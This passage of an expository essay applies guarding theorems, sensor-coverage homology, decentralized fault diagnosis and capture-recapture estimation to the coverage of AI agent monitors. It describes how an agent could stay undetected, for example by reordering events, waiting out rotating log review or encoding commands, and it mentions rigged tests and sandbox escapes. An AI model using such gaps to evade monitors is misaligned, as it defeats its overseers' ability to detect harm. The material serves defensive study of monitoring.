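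In the original art gallery problem, the guards don't have to be able to see one another. Michael and Pinciu (2003), in *Art gallery theorems for guarded guards*, required every guard to be visible to at least one other, and corrected a formula from earlier work. A stricter version requires the guards to form one connected network, so that a message can pass between any two of them along lines of sight. Florentino, Moy and Muth (2020), in *Cooperative Half-Guards in Art Galleries*, credit Hernández-Peñalver with finding how many guards that version needs.

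| Requirement | Guards needed in the worst case | For 30 walls |
|---|---|---|
| Some guard sees every point | $\lfloor n/3 \rfloor$ | 10 |
| In addition, every guard is visible to another | $\lfloor (3n-1)/7 \rfloor$ | 12 |
| In addition, all guards form one connected network | $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor - 1$ | 14 |

Mutual watching requires surprisingly few extra guards here. Two are enough to ensure that somebody sees each guard, and two more connect them all. In very large galleries, the increase in guards approaches 29% for the first requirement and 50% for the second. These figures compare worst cases, and a particular building can need a larger proportional increase. For example, one guard can watch a triangular room, but a second is needed if that guard must also be watched.

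The middle row also allows a weak arrangement, in which twelve guards could stand in six pairs, each out of sight of the others. Ahadi, Biniaz and colleagues (2025) explain in *Guarding Polygons With Mutually Visible π-Guards* that guards are guarded so that when something goes wrong with one, another can learn of it. If both members of an isolated pair failed together, no other guard would know. The connected network avoids isolated pairs, but it may still depend on one guard in the middle to stay connected.

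Narrowing the guards' vision increases the number needed by less than one might expect. Florentino, Moy and Muth gave each guard a 180° field of view and counted two guards as connected only if each could see the other. The worst case still required $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor - 1$ guards. Ahadi and colleagues also used 180° guards, but required only that each guard share a mutual line of sight with one other. However, their guards had to stand at corners, and two guards at the same corner did not count as watching each other, a rule meant to avoid collusion. Under these rules, some galleries need $(2n-2)/3$ guards, and $4n/5$ are always enough for galleries with at least eight walls.

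For 31 walls, the worst case needs between 20 and 24 guards under these rules, compared with 14 for the connected network. Connecting the network is a stricter requirement, so the extra guards must come from the limits on where guards can stand and which pairs count. A company that can attach monitors only to its existing logs is in a somewhat similar position, and it may need fewer monitors if it first changes what the logs record.

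### Having several guards see every point

A gallery with the minimum number of guards usually has places that only one guard can see. k-coverage fixes this by requiring that each point be visible to at least $k$ guards, so that any $k-1$ can fail and one will remain. If guards can share a spot, the owner of a gallery with $n$ walls can replace each guard with a cluster of $k$, for a total of $k\lfloor n/3 \rfloor$. The comb-shaped gallery needs that many, because each tooth needs $k$ guards of its own. Triple coverage of a gallery with 30 walls therefore takes 30 guards in the worst case.

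*Super Guarding and Dark Rays in Art Galleries* (MIT CompGeom Group, Akitaya and colleagues, 2024) proves that $(k+2)\lfloor n/3 \rfloor$ guards are always enough when guards cannot share a spot and block one another's view. That is 50 guards in the same example, so the true worst case lies between 30 and 50. In a convex room, where no corner points inwards, blocking never adds more than two guards to the number needed. A triangular room needs 5 guards for 4-coverage and 12 for 10-coverage.

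Software monitors don't block one another's view, so simple multiplication is the better guide for them. But the AI version of a cluster is $k$ copies of one model reading the same log. The others keep working if one copy crashes, but an error in the log makes them all wrong. Whether they protect against a misjudgement depends on how often they make the same mistakes.

In the web shop's table, the deleted backups and the private purchase each appear in only one monitor's view, so no selection of these three monitors gives 2-coverage. To get it, the owner would need a second, independent record of each, such as an inventory of the backups and a bank statement for the purchase.

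### Finding holes without a map

Set cover needs a complete table, and the art gallery theorem needs a floor plan. Suppose instead that an aircraft scatters sensors over a field and nobody knows where they land. Each sensor covers a disc around itself and can detect which others are within radio range, but can't measure distances or directions. De Silva and Ghrist showed in *Coordinate-Free Coverage in Sensor Networks with Controlled Boundaries via Homology* that the sensors' lists of neighbours are sometimes enough to prove that the discs cover the whole field.

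They first draw a link between any two sensors in range of each other. Wherever three sensors are all in range of one another, they fill in the triangle between them, and they treat larger groups in the same way. The result is called a Rips complex. They also assume that each disc's radius, $r_c$, is at least $r_b/\sqrt{3}$, where $r_b$ is the radio range. This guarantees that the discs around the three corners of any filled triangle cover it. The hardest triangle to cover has all sides equal to $r_b$, and its centre is exactly $r_b/\sqrt{3}$ from each corner.

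Other versions use a looser condition and draw a link whenever two discs overlap. Three discs can overlap in pairs and still leave a small hole in the middle, which is hidden when the triangle is filled in. *Coordinate-Free Quantification of Coverage in Dynamic Sensor Networks* (Gamble, Chintakunta and Krim, 2014) gives the hidden area as about 7% in the worst case, but discs that just touch in a regular triangular grid leave about 9% uncovered. The paper reports that the loss is far below 1% when sensors are scattered randomly.

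A ring of four sensors shows what we can and can't tell about coverage from the links between sensors. Sensors A, B, C and D are at the corners of a square field. Each has a radio range of 10 metres and covers a disc of radius 5.8 metres.

- If the sides are 10 metres long, neighbouring sensors are just in range, but opposite corners are 14.1 metres apart and have no link. The centre is 7.1 metres from every sensor, so there is a hole in the middle.
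- If the sides are 8 metres long, opposite corners are 11.3 metres apart and still have no link. But the centre is now only 5.7 metres from every sensor, and the discs cover the whole square.

The sensors report the same four links in both cases, so no method that uses only the links can tell the two fields apart.

A fifth sensor, E, in range of all four creates four filled triangles: ABE, BCE, CDE and DAE. Each link to E belongs to two of these triangles, while each side of the square belongs to only one. If links that belong to two triangles cancel out, only the outline of the field remains. The triangles therefore fill the square, and the discs cover it, wherever E is.

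The general criterion works in the same way. A known ring of sensors, the fence, runs along the edge of the field, and each fence sensor is in range of the next. The discs cover the field if one can choose filled triangles so that all their sides cancel except along the fence. In the language of homology, the branch of mathematics that counts holes, the condition is that there exists

$$[\alpha] \in H_2(\mathcal{R},\mathcal{F}) \quad\text{with}\quad \partial\alpha \neq 0.$$

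Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the Rips complex, $\mathcal{F}$ is the fence, $\alpha$ is the chosen collection of triangles, and $\partial\alpha$ is the sides left after cancelling. A computer can search for such a collection with ordinary linear algebra.

This works because the chosen triangles are like a rubber sheet attached to the fence all the way round. The discs cover every triangle, so if the discs missed a point of the field, the sheet would miss it too. But a sheet attached all the way round can't miss a point inside the fence without tearing, so the discs must cover the whole field.

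The criterion is sufficient but not necessary. It fails for the four sensors in the 8-metre square, even though their discs cover the whole square. A later paper, *Coverage in sensor networks via persistent homology* (de Silva and Ghrist, 2007), replaces the ordered fence with sensors that detect only that the edge is near, and describes that test as conservative too. If either test fails, it is still unknown whether coverage is complete.

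*Coverage and Hole-Detection in Sensor Networks via Homology*, by Ghrist and Muhammad, gives a test for proving that a hole exists. Its sensors distinguish strong signals from nearby neighbours and weak signals from more distant ones. If a loop of strong links remains unfilled even after the weak links are added, there is definitely a hole. In one simulation, the strong links produced two unfilled loops. The weak links filled one, and the other surrounded the real hole. This test can miss holes, so using it together with the test for full coverage divides networks into those that are certainly covered, those that certainly have a hole, and those that remain undecided.

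An undecided network can still be repaired. If an empty loop has $N$ sensors, it is enough to enlarge their discs to a radius of

$$r' = \frac{r_b}{2\sin(\pi/N)}.$$

For the ring of four this is 7.1 metres, which closes the hole in the larger square and is unnecessary in the smaller one, so nobody has to find out which square it is. De Silva and Ghrist also showed that if two sensors are in range but fail to detect each other, the criterion may fail where it would otherwise have succeeded, but it will never certify a field that has a hole.

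### Holes that move

When the sensors move, the holes move too, and an intruder may be able to stay inside them. An evasion path is a continuous route that never enters any sensor's disc. A network can have a hole at every moment and still have no evasion path, for example if a second hole opens elsewhere before the first one closes and the two never connect. An intruder can also evade the sensors even if they cover each point of the field at one time or another.

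De Silva and Ghrist extended their criterion to this case by stacking the complexes for successive moments on top of one another. If a sheet of covered space separates the start from the end, no intruder can get through undetected. As before, some safe networks fail the test. Adams and Carlsson (2013) looked for an exact test, but proved in *Evasion Paths in Mobile Sensor Networks* that no such test can rely on connectivity data alone.

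Their proof uses two networks in which a line of sensors divides the field into an upper and a lower half:

1. At first, discs cover the lower half, so any intruder must be in the upper half. The sensors in the lower half then withdraw to the edge, leaving the line as the only barrier.
2. In the first network, part of the line bulges upwards and closes around a pocket of the upper half, possibly with the intruder inside. The pocket then opens downwards. Sensors flood the upper half, but the intruder has already escaped into the lower half.
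3. In the second network, the bulge points downwards. It closes around an empty pocket of the lower half and then opens upwards. The intruder is still in the upper half when the sensors flood it.

At every moment, the same groups of sensors overlap in both networks, including groups of three or more. Whether the intruder can escape depends on which side of the line the pocket is on, and the overlaps don't show this.

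Adams and Carlsson can settle the matter in a flat field where the covered region always stays in one piece, provided each sensor also measures the distance to its overlapping neighbours and their clockwise order. Karkos and Adams (2023) report in *Time-Varying Spaces and Mobile Sensor Networks* that, a decade later, it was still unknown whether overlaps and clockwise order are enough without the distances. *The space of sections of a smooth function* (2020) gives another exact condition, which also uses information about the boundary of the covered region.

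Even the inexact tests have practical uses. Gamble and colleagues used snapshots of a moving network to track when each hole appeared, merged, split or closed, and roughly how large it was. Someone overseeing AI monitors could keep a similar history of which logs went unread and for how long.

### What changes when the guards are AI monitors

Some of this carries over well. A table of behaviours and monitors is easy to make and shows which behaviours depend on a single monitor. The three possible verdicts are also useful. Catching a planted test case is evidence that a monitor covers similar behaviour, while missing it reveals a hole. A coverage report should list everything untested as undecided instead of counting it as covered.

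The geometry carries over much less well. Three sensors that stand close together cover the ground between them, but knowing that three monitors each share a log with the other two doesn't tell us whether they cover what lies "between" their views. There is also no agreed way to say which behaviours are close to one another. A monitor's view can also have holes. For example, it might recognise a destructive command in plain text but miss the same command in encoded form. The proofs of the sensor theorems depend on the discs having no such holes.

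An agent can also move more freely than Adams and Carlsson's intruder, which has to move continuously and can't jump from one hole to another. The agent can stop using one log and start using another in its next action. Suppose the web shop has one strong monitor, which reads a different agent's log each day. It reads every log over the week, but on any given day it leaves four of the five agents' logs unread. An unpredictable schedule would make this harder to exploit, but closing one gap before the next opens offers little protection if the agent can wait.

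The fence is also hard to reproduce. De Silva and Ghrist assume a field with a known edge and sensors all along it, but nobody can draw a line around everything an agent might do. The closest equivalent is a sandbox, a sealed environment in which every action must pass through a few controlled exits. A company can list those exits and monitor each one, provided the seal holds. It did not hold in the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, so the controls on the exits need testing as much as the monitors do.

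Set cover has a similar problem when the list of behaviours is incomplete. The monitors it selects can catch every behaviour on the list and still miss one that nobody thought of, just as Anthropic's February list of risks left out its feedback platforms. Estimating what the list is missing requires statistics rather than a better covering algorithm.

Finally, these theorems assume that guards are honest. A guard who sees a theft always counts as having caught it, and even the "guarded guards" only have to be visible to one another. A false report does more damage than a missing one. Suppose that A and C in the 10-metre square falsely report that they are in range of each other. The complex then contains the triangles ABC and ACD, whose shared edge AC cancels, leaving only the fence as their boundary. The criterion therefore certifies that the discs cover the field, even though the hole in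 the middle remains.

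## Which behaviours look harmless to every monitor?

Honest and accurate monitors can still all miss a harmful behaviour if each receives exactly what some harmless behaviour would have produced. The overlap tests for sensors cannot find such gaps, because they depend only on which views overlap, not on what the monitors receive in them. Engineers who diagnose faults in machinery and networks face the same problem. They describe a machine as a partially observed discrete-event system, which moves from state to state through separate events, only some of which leave a record.

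Sampath and colleagues set out the standard theory for one observer in 1995. The observer knows the system's possible states and the events that move it between them, but faults leave no record of their own. The system is diagnosable if the observer can always be certain of a fault within some fixed number of steps after it happens. In *Decentralized failure diagnosis of discrete event systems* (2006), Qiu and Kumar extended this to several observers that have their own sensors and do not communicate. They call a system codiagnosable if at least one observer detects each failure within a bounded delay. The owner of the web shop would like to guarantee the same thing, with monitors as the observers and harmful acts as the failures.

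### The same two events in a different order

Suppose an agent in the web shop reads the customer list and sends an encrypted message to an outside supplier. The file monitor receives only file reads, and the message monitor receives only the fact that a message went out. The shop forbids reading the list before sending the message, because the message could then contain customer data. The list can't be in the message if the agent sends it first.

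| What the agent does | File monitor receives | Message monitor receives |
|---|---|---|
| Reads, then sends (forbidden) | one read | one message |
| Sends, then reads (allowed) | one read | one message |

Neither monitor can tell the two orders apart.

For whole sequences of events, called runs, a coverage gap still means that what each monitor receives from the harmful run also fits some harmless run. *The Complexity of Codiagnosability for Discrete Event and Timed Systems* (Cassez, 2010) states this condition with a deadline. The monitors have failed only if the ambiguity remains a given number of steps after the harm, since later events sometimes resolve it. For example, the mail program might save a copy of each message to disk. A file monitor that also received writes would then receive the read and the write in a different order in each case, which would reveal the order the agent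 had used.

The condition counts any possible harmless run, however unlikely, so it shows when a monitor can be certain, not when it should raise an alarm. Suppose 1,000 of the shop's sessions each week contain one read and one message, and 10 of those have them in the forbidden order. Flagging all 1,000 would catch every violation but raise 99 false alarms for each real one. That may be acceptable if a leak would do serious harm and a check takes a few seconds.

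### What the combined logs show

Sending both logs to one place is the obvious remedy, but it can fail. Tripakis (2004), in *Distributed Observation Problems*, shows why with essentially the same example. The two logs together contain one read and one message, whichever came first. Recovering the order requires a sufficiently accurate shared clock or something equivalent. If the logs' clocks can disagree by two seconds and the events are one second apart, the timestamps may show them in the wrong order.

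Timestamps can also help a single monitor. In one of Cassez's examples, the same event occurs after two units of time in a harmful run and after three in a harmless one. The monitor can tell the two runs apart only if its log records when the event occurred.

Another way to recover the order is to collect the logs often. Giua, Mahulea and Seatzu (2017), in *Decentralized Observability of Discrete Event Systems with Synchronizations*, study a coordinator that requests the latest entries from every site. If every event appears in some site's log and the coordinator requests entries after each event, it can recover the full order. If it waits until there are ten reads and ten messages, 184,756 different orders fit the logs. The paper's method calculates how long the coordinator can safely wait at each point, but it assumes that the coordinator knows how many events have happened, which is hard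 to arrange when agents act at irregular times.

For some harms, the order of the steps doesn't matter. In the split leak, the customer list becomes public whether it is copied into the folder before or after the folder is opened, as long as the folder stays open. The leak is visible in the combined logs if both logs use the same name for the folder.

*Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems*, by Tripakis and Rudie, gives an abstract example that also depends only on counting. In the web shop, this could be an agent that at first asks for approval before each outside message but later stops asking and only sends. Suppose it has obtained one approval and sent two messages. A monitor that receives only approvals can't rule out an honest run with one approval and one message. A monitor that receives only messages can't rule out an honest run with two of each. Anyone with both logs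 can see that an approval is missing.

| Harm | Separate monitors | Combined logs, order unknown | Combined logs, order known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer list read before an outside message | missed | missed | found |
| Messages without approval | missed | found | found |
| Split leak | missed | found | found |
| Backups deleted through an unlogged web page | missed | missed | missed |

A separate collector can combine the logs without giving the monitors a shared channel they could use to collude.

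### Searching for a harm that stays ambiguous

With only two events, it is easy to find the look-alike run by hand. For larger systems, Cassez describes a search that runs several copies of the system side by side and keeps what the monitors receive matched:

1. Make one copy of the system that can follow a harmful path. Make one more copy for each monitor, and delete every harmful step from these, so that they can follow only harmless paths.
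2. Start all the copies in the system's initial state.
3. Whenever the harmful copy produces an event that a monitor receives, that monitor's copy has to produce the same event at the same moment. A monitor's copy may also make moves of its own, provided that the monitor would not receive them.
4. List every combination of states that the copies can reach together.
5. Look for a combination in which the harm has happened and the harmful copy can keep going indefinitely while the others still match it. If there is a deadline, it is enough that the harmful copy can keep going until the deadline has passed.

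If the search finds such a combination, the path to it describes the gap exactly. It contains a harmful run and, for each monitor, a harmless run that looks the same to that monitor. If the search finds none, some monitor can always detect the harm in time. Here is a path it would find in the web shop.

| Move | Harmful copy | File monitor's copy | Message monitor's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | sends | |
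| 2 | reads | reads | |
| 3 | sends | | sends |
| 4 | | | reads |

The file monitor's copy can make the first move alone because the file monitor does not receive messages. After the fourth move, the harmful copy has broken the rule and the other two copies have obeyed it. If the agent does nothing more, no later event will separate them. Both monitors' copies have also taken the same path (send, then read), so a single harmless run explains both logs, and combining the logs without times doesn't help.

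### Why the search becomes so large

The agent in this example has five states: it has done nothing, only read, only sent, sent and then read, or read and then sent. The monitors' copies can't enter the forbidden state, which leaves them four each. For two monitors there are at most $5 \times 4^2 = 80$ combinations. Ten monitors bring the number to about 5.2 million, and twenty to about 5.5 trillion. In general, a system with $s$ states and $n$ monitors has on the order of

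$$s^{\,n+1}$$

combinations, so each new monitor multiplies the size of the search by roughly the number of states.

A much better method probably doesn't exist, because Cassez proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete. A computer can solve it with a reasonable amount of memory, but a method that was fast for every system would also give fast solutions to many other problems that most computer scientists believe have none. Qiu and Kumar's tests take time polynomial in the size of the system, which is consistent with Cassez's result if the number of monitors is fixed.

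A network of agents that monitor one another poses a further difficulty because the system itself has many parts. Miao, Jančar and colleagues show in *Diagnosability Verification for Automata and Petri Nets* that, even with one observer, the exponent almost certainly has to grow with the number of parts. If each of the shop's five agents has ten states, the whole shop has up to 100,000. If all five also act as monitors, the search needs six copies of the shop and has up to $10^{30}$ combinations. Many of these may be unreachable, but each added agent still increases the exponent in two ways, because it adds a part to the shop and another copy of the shop to the search.

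The owner can partly get round this by testing monitors in pairs. Adding a monitor never takes information away from the others, so if two monitors are enough to catch every version of a harm, the owner can ignore the rest. In the read-and-send example, testing all 190 pairs among twenty monitors means checking at most 15,200 combinations instead of 5.5 trillion. Even if every pair misses some version of the harm, the full network may still catch them all, because different monitors may catch different versions. The owner can also repeat the search with one monitor left out, to find out whether the network would still catch every version without it.

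Passing the search with no deadline for detection is a weak guarantee, because detection can take as many steps as there are combinations in which the harm has happened, which might be millions. For a deleted backup or a leaked list, the owner should set a deadline and run the search with it.

### Can a program tell whether combined logs are enough?

The matched-copies search applies to monitors that judge separately. If the monitors combine their logs, the question is whether a harmful run has a single harmless run that matches it in every log. Tripakis proved in *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control* (2001) that this question is undecidable for two or more monitors, even though it involves only two runs. This means that no program can answer it correctly for every system. His 2004 report gives another proof. The result holds even for systems with finitely many states,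 if the logs don't show how their events interleave.

The difficulty comes from the order of events. A harmless run that has to match the harmful run in only one log can produce each recorded event at the same moment, but one that has to match it in two logs may have to produce its events in a different order. Suppose the harmful run alternates between reads and messages 1,000 times, while the harmless run does all its reads before sending anything. Both leave 1,000 reads in one log and 1,000 messages in the other. A search that keeps the reads matched has to keep track of about 1,000 messages that the harmless run has not yet sent. Runs can be any length, so this backlog has no limit, and the list of combinations is no longer finite.

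This search fails, and Tripakis showed that every other method does too, because a program that could answer the log question could also solve a problem that mathematicians had already proved undecidable.

Despite this result, combined logs can still be useful, and a particular network may still be possible to analyse. A real deployment is also finite. Giua and colleagues point out that the question becomes decidable once runs have a maximum length, because a computer can then compare all of them. This can still be impractical, since ten kinds of event allow $10^{20}$ sequences of just 20 events. Collecting logs frequently therefore helps the analysis as well, because it divides a long run into short stretches.

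Undecidability also arises only when the model rules out some orders of events. For AI agents it is safer to assume that they might do anything in any order, and in that case Tripakis has a test that always gives an answer. Combined logs are enough exactly when two conditions hold:

- A single monitor that received every recorded event in order could recognise the harm.
- Swapping two neighbouring events that no monitor receives together never turns a harmful run into a harmless one, or the reverse.

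The read-and-send example fails the second condition. So does the approvals example, because an unrestricted agent could send a message first and get approval afterwards, and the totals would still agree. Counting worked earlier only because we assumed the agent would behave in a particular way. The remedy in both cases is to give one monitor both kinds of event in order, for example by recording them where the agent issues its commands.

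Monitors may also need to keep their full logs. In another of Tripakis's examples, the rule depends on a count across two monitors' logs for each interval between consecutive events that both monitors receive. Each monitor would have to keep a separate figure for every interval, so no fixed-size summary is enough. Fixed-size summaries work wherever full logs would if agents can act in any order and no two monitors receive the same kind of event. This guarantee does not extend to a network in which each monitor forwards only a suspicion score, because the score may omit details needed for the comparison.

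Sengupta and Tripakis (2002) proved in *Decentralized diagnosability of regular languages is undecidable* that letting the monitors message one another doesn't remove the problem in general. But it can help in particular cases. In *Decentralized/distributed failure diagnosis and supervisory control of discrete event systems*, Qiu (2005) builds the communication delays into the system model, which turns the problem back into one about separate observers.

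### AI agents without a complete model

All of these tests start from a model of what the system can do, and nobody has a complete one for an agent built on a language model. A company can still model the agent's tools and permissions and assume the agent can use them in any order. If the matched-copies search finds no gap in this model, there is none among the events the model includes. If it does find a gap, the harmless look-alike might be something the agent would never do. The search also misses any route the model leaves out. In the web shop, it would find the deleted backups only if somebody had included the hosting company's web page in the model.

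Many monitors use less information than they receive. *Why Formal Monitors Fail* (Zhang, 2026) studies monitors that apply fixed rules to an agent's sequence of tool calls. Each rule is set off when a particular call follows a trigger within a few steps. Such a monitor can't distinguish between two sequences that set off no rule, even if the log clearly shows that one of them is an attack.

Zhang proves a simple limit on recall, the share of attacks that the monitor catches. If $p_1^* \ge p_2^* \ge \dots$ are the shares of attacks that follow each pattern, from the most common down, then $n$ rules have

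$$\text{recall} \le p_1^* + p_2^* + \dots + p_n^*.$$

He derived eight rules from 847 test attacks on GPT-4o mini, then ran the same attacks on eight models, most of them now fairly old.

| Model | Zhang's limit for eight rules | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 98% | 75% |
| GPT-4o mini | 97% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 25% |
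| Gemini Flash-Lite | 31% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27% | 6% |

Judging by recall, a rule set can work well on one model and almost fail on another. The limits are rougher estimates, because Zhang estimated the patterns from attacks that the monitor had missed, not from all attacks. In his figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seven largest groups contain 54 of the 135 missed attacks (40%), which does not fit a limit of 27% for eight rules. He also derived new rules from attacks on Gemini itself and found no improvement, which he attributes to the limit. But recall was only 6%, well below the 27% limit, so something else must have held the new rules back.

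The proof also depends on each rule covering only one pattern. A broader rule could cover many and exceed the limit, though it would probably match more harmless behaviour too. Zhang had to switch off two of his eight rules because each raised false alarms on more than 5% of harmless tasks. A monitor that receives only whether a rule has fired cannot distinguish the attacks that set off these two rules from the harmless tasks that did, even if their logs are very different.

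Nguyen and colleagues describe a pattern that spreads across a fleet of agents and is too faint to notice in any single log. In their illustration, which does not appear to be a measured incident, escalations rise by one percentage point. This is 1.3 standard deviations above normal, below the alarm threshold of 2. Because the pattern resembles ordinary random variation, more data can help reveal it. If ten agents each show the same rise and their normal variation is independent, the combined rise is $1.3 \times \sqrt{10}$, or about 4.1 standard deviations, well above the threshold. The totals are enough to detect this rise without knowing the order of events.

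However, the agents' variation may not be independent, since a busy day or a software update can affect all of them at once. If the correlation between any two agents is 0.5, the combined rise for ten agents is only about 1.8 standard deviations, and it stays below 2 however many agents the company adds. To detect the pattern, the company would need to account for the shared causes, for instance by comparing the fleet with similar agents that had the same workload and update.

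## How can misbehaviour that no monitor has seen be estimated?

The search for look-alike runs covers only the events in its model, and set cover handles only the behaviours on a list. Statisticians can also estimate what a list leaves out from how often each item on it has been found. There are probably many more left to find if most items turned up only once, and few if most turned up repeatedly.

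Ecologists use capture-recapture methods to count animals, and epidemiologists use them to count patients missing from medical records. These methods can also estimate how much misbehaviour AI monitors miss, but they fail when some misbehaviour has no chance of being flagged. Detecting that kind requires planted test cases or a random review of activity that no monitor flagged.

### Estimating the total from two monitors

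Suppose monitor A flags 60 sessions and monitor B flags 50, with 30 in common, and all the flags are correct. B caught half of the cases that A caught. If B also catches half of all the misbehaviour there is, then its 50 flags are half of the total, and the total is 100:

$$\hat N = \frac{60 \times 50}{30} = 100.$$

The monitors flagged 80 different sessions between them out of an estimated 100, so about 20 remain unseen. This method is called capture–recapture because ecologists use it to estimate fish populations by marking the first catch and counting the marked fish in the second.

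If there are also 50 sessions with rigged tests that both monitors always classify as routine work, A still flags 60 sessions, B still flags 50, and 30 of these are still flagged by both. The estimate stays at 100, but the true total is now 150, and the monitors have missed 70 cases instead of 20. Because the flags are unchanged, studying them more carefully could not reveal the error.

*Bias correction in multiple-systems estimation* gives a form of the method that makes the assumption explicit. Let $m_{11}$ be the number of cases that both monitors flag, $m_{10}$ and $m_{01}$ the numbers that only A or only B flags, and $m_{00}$ the number that neither flags. The odds ratio *Bias correction in multiple-systems estimation* (2023) uses is

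$$\theta = \frac{m_{11}\,m_{00}}{m_{10}\,m_{01}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m_{00} = \theta\,\frac{m_{10}\,m_{01}}{m_{11}} = 20\,\theta$$

in this example. Capture–recapture assumes that $\theta = 1$, meaning that a flag from A makes a flag from B neither more nor less likely. With the 50 rigged tests, the true value is 3.5. The company can't calculate $\theta$ from its flags, because that would require knowing $m_{00}$.

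The company may still be able to set limits on the odds ratio $\theta$. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) shows how to turn these into limits on the total number of cases. If the company has good reason to think that $\theta$ is between 1 and 4, there are between 20 and 80 unseen cases, and the total is between 100 and 160. The evidence for that range has to come from a source other than the flags, such as a set of sessions that people have read in full.

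### Why similar monitors make the estimate too low

Two AI monitors with similar training are likely to do well on the same cases. Suppose there are 100 bad sessions. Each monitor flags 90% of the 50 obvious ones and 10% of the 50 subtle ones, and within each group the monitors err independently. On average, each monitor flags 50 sessions, and 41 of these are flagged by both. The estimated total is $50 \times 50 / 41 \approx 61$. Together the monitors flag 59 sessions, so the estimate implies that they missed about 2, when they actually missed 41.

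Epidemiologists have the same problem when one group of doctors supplies several databases. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes hospital practitioners who code diagnoses for one database and often also report cases to the others. A case they overlook can then be missing from all of them, which makes the estimate of total cases too low.

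The estimate can also be too high. *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* explains that this happens when appearing in one count makes a person less likely to appear in another. Specialised monitors could cause the same error. If A mostly catches bad payments and B mostly catches bad code, they will have few cases in common even if they miss almost nothing.

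False alarms also push the estimate up, because two monitors rarely raise the same one. If A and B in the first example each add 10 false flags that the other doesn't raise, the estimate becomes $70 \times 60 / 30 = 140$. Somebody therefore has to confirm the flags before using the formula.

A company with only two monitors cannot test whether they are independent, as *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* points out for two sources of patient data. A third monitor allows the company to estimate how each pair depends on one another, but this always requires one assumption, because the company never observes one of the eight possible patterns of flags, the one in which no monitor flags the case. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) notes that the standard model has to set one parameter to zero, usually the one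 for the interaction between all the lists, which here are the monitors. For three monitors, this means assuming that monitors A and B are equally dependent whether or not monitor C flagged the case. A blind spot that all three share breaks this assumption. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) adds that the assumption becomes harder to interpret with more than three lists.

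An experiment with known faults shows that capture–recapture can work when the checkers are very different. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, inserted faults into 140 extracts from scientific tables. A program with fixed rules flagged 92 of the extracts, an AI auditor flagged 65, and together they flagged 112, which means that both flagged 45. From these counts, capture–recapture would estimate 133 faulty extracts, only 5% below the true number. The program was better at the faults its rules described, while the auditor caught some that required comparing columns and units.

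Repeated readings by one auditor are much less informative. In another of Dong's experiments, an AI auditor read 110 defective programs eight times each and flagged 33 of them at least once. A curve fitted to these results levels off at about 35 programs. Dong calls this figure an extrapolation because the auditor was still finding new cases at the eighth reading. Forty readings by six families of models flagged 78. Some of those flags may have been for the wrong reason, because pooling auditors also produced many flags on correct code. Even so, the curve for one auditor estimates how many programs that auditor would flag with more attempts, which can be far below the number that are defective.

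### What Chao's estimator can repair

Anne Chao's estimator allows for some cases being harder to catch than others. If the monitors have found $n$ different cases, of which $f_1$ have exactly one flag and $f_2$ have exactly two, the estimated total is

$$\hat N = n + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2},$$

the form that *A covariate adjustment for zero-truncated approaches* (2009) gives. To see where it comes from, suppose that each of $N$ cases receives $\lambda$ flags on average, at random. The expected numbers of cases with zero, one and two flags are then

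$$f_0 = Ne^{-\lambda}, \qquad f_1 = N\lambda e^{-\lambda}, \qquad f_2 = \tfrac12 N\lambda^2 e^{-\lambda},$$

and $f_1^2/(2f_2)$ works out to exactly $f_0$, the number nobody has seen. If $\lambda$ differs between cases, $f_1^2/(2f_2)$ is smaller than $f_0$. The formula then gives a lower bound, which is how *Population size estimation based upon ratios of recapture probabilities* (2011) treats it.

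If ten monitors instead of two review the same 50 obvious and 50 subtle sessions, they find about 83 on average. Exactly one monitor flags 19 of these, and exactly two flag another 10. From these counts, Chao's formula estimates a total of 101, close to the true 100, which removes almost all of the error that shared difficulty caused.

Chao's estimator does less well if there are also 50 very subtle sessions, each of which a monitor flags only 1% of the time. The estimate rises to about 116, but the true total is now 150. If the monitors never flag those 50 sessions at all, the estimate goes back to 101. The estimator can therefore correct for cases that are hard to catch only if the monitors catch some of them.

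More advanced statistics don't remove this limit. *Estimating the number of classes* (2007) argues that without further assumptions the data can support a lower bound on the total but no upper bound. Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, suggest estimating only the number of cases whose chance of detection exceeds some threshold. A company could then report that there were about 100 cases its monitors had at least a 5% chance of catching. That figure would leave out cases that were harder to detect, but it would be much easier to defend than an estimate of all misbehaviour.

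### The chance that the next case is of a new type

Often the number of missed cases matters less than whether the next incident will be of a new type. Suppose the web shop has sorted 200 confirmed incidents into types, and 12 of the types have occurred only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, the next incident has about a 6% chance (12/200) of being a new type.

The reasoning is short. Put the 200 incidents and the next one in random order. The last incident is of a new type exactly when its type occurs once among all 201. Every incident is equally likely to come last, so the chance equals the expected number of types that occur once, divided by 201. For $n$ incidents in general,

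$$P(\text{new type}) = \frac{E[\text{types occurring once among } n+1]}{n+1} \approx \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

Here $f_1$ is the number of types that have occurred exactly once. On average, the estimate is too high by at most $1/n$.

A single estimate can be much further off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that holds for any distribution of types. With 95% confidence, the error is at most about 36 percentage points for 200 incidents, which is too loose a bound to be useful, and at most 5 points for 10,000. Typical errors are smaller than this worst case. In an example from *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026), a language model answers one question fifteen times, and three answers occur once. The estimate is 20% and the correct value is 21%, but with so few answers, one more or one fewer single occurrence would have changed the estimate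 by almost 7 points.

The estimate also depends on the definition of a type. If every incident counts as its own type, the chance that the next incident is a new type is always 100%, and if all incidents count as one type, it is zero. A practical rule is to count an incident as a new type if none of the fixes for earlier incidents would have prevented it.

#### Use in software testing

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018), short for "Software Testing and Analysis as Discovery of Species", applied these ideas to fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on enormous numbers of automatically generated inputs. Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images. The "species" were the different paths that inputs take through the program's code.

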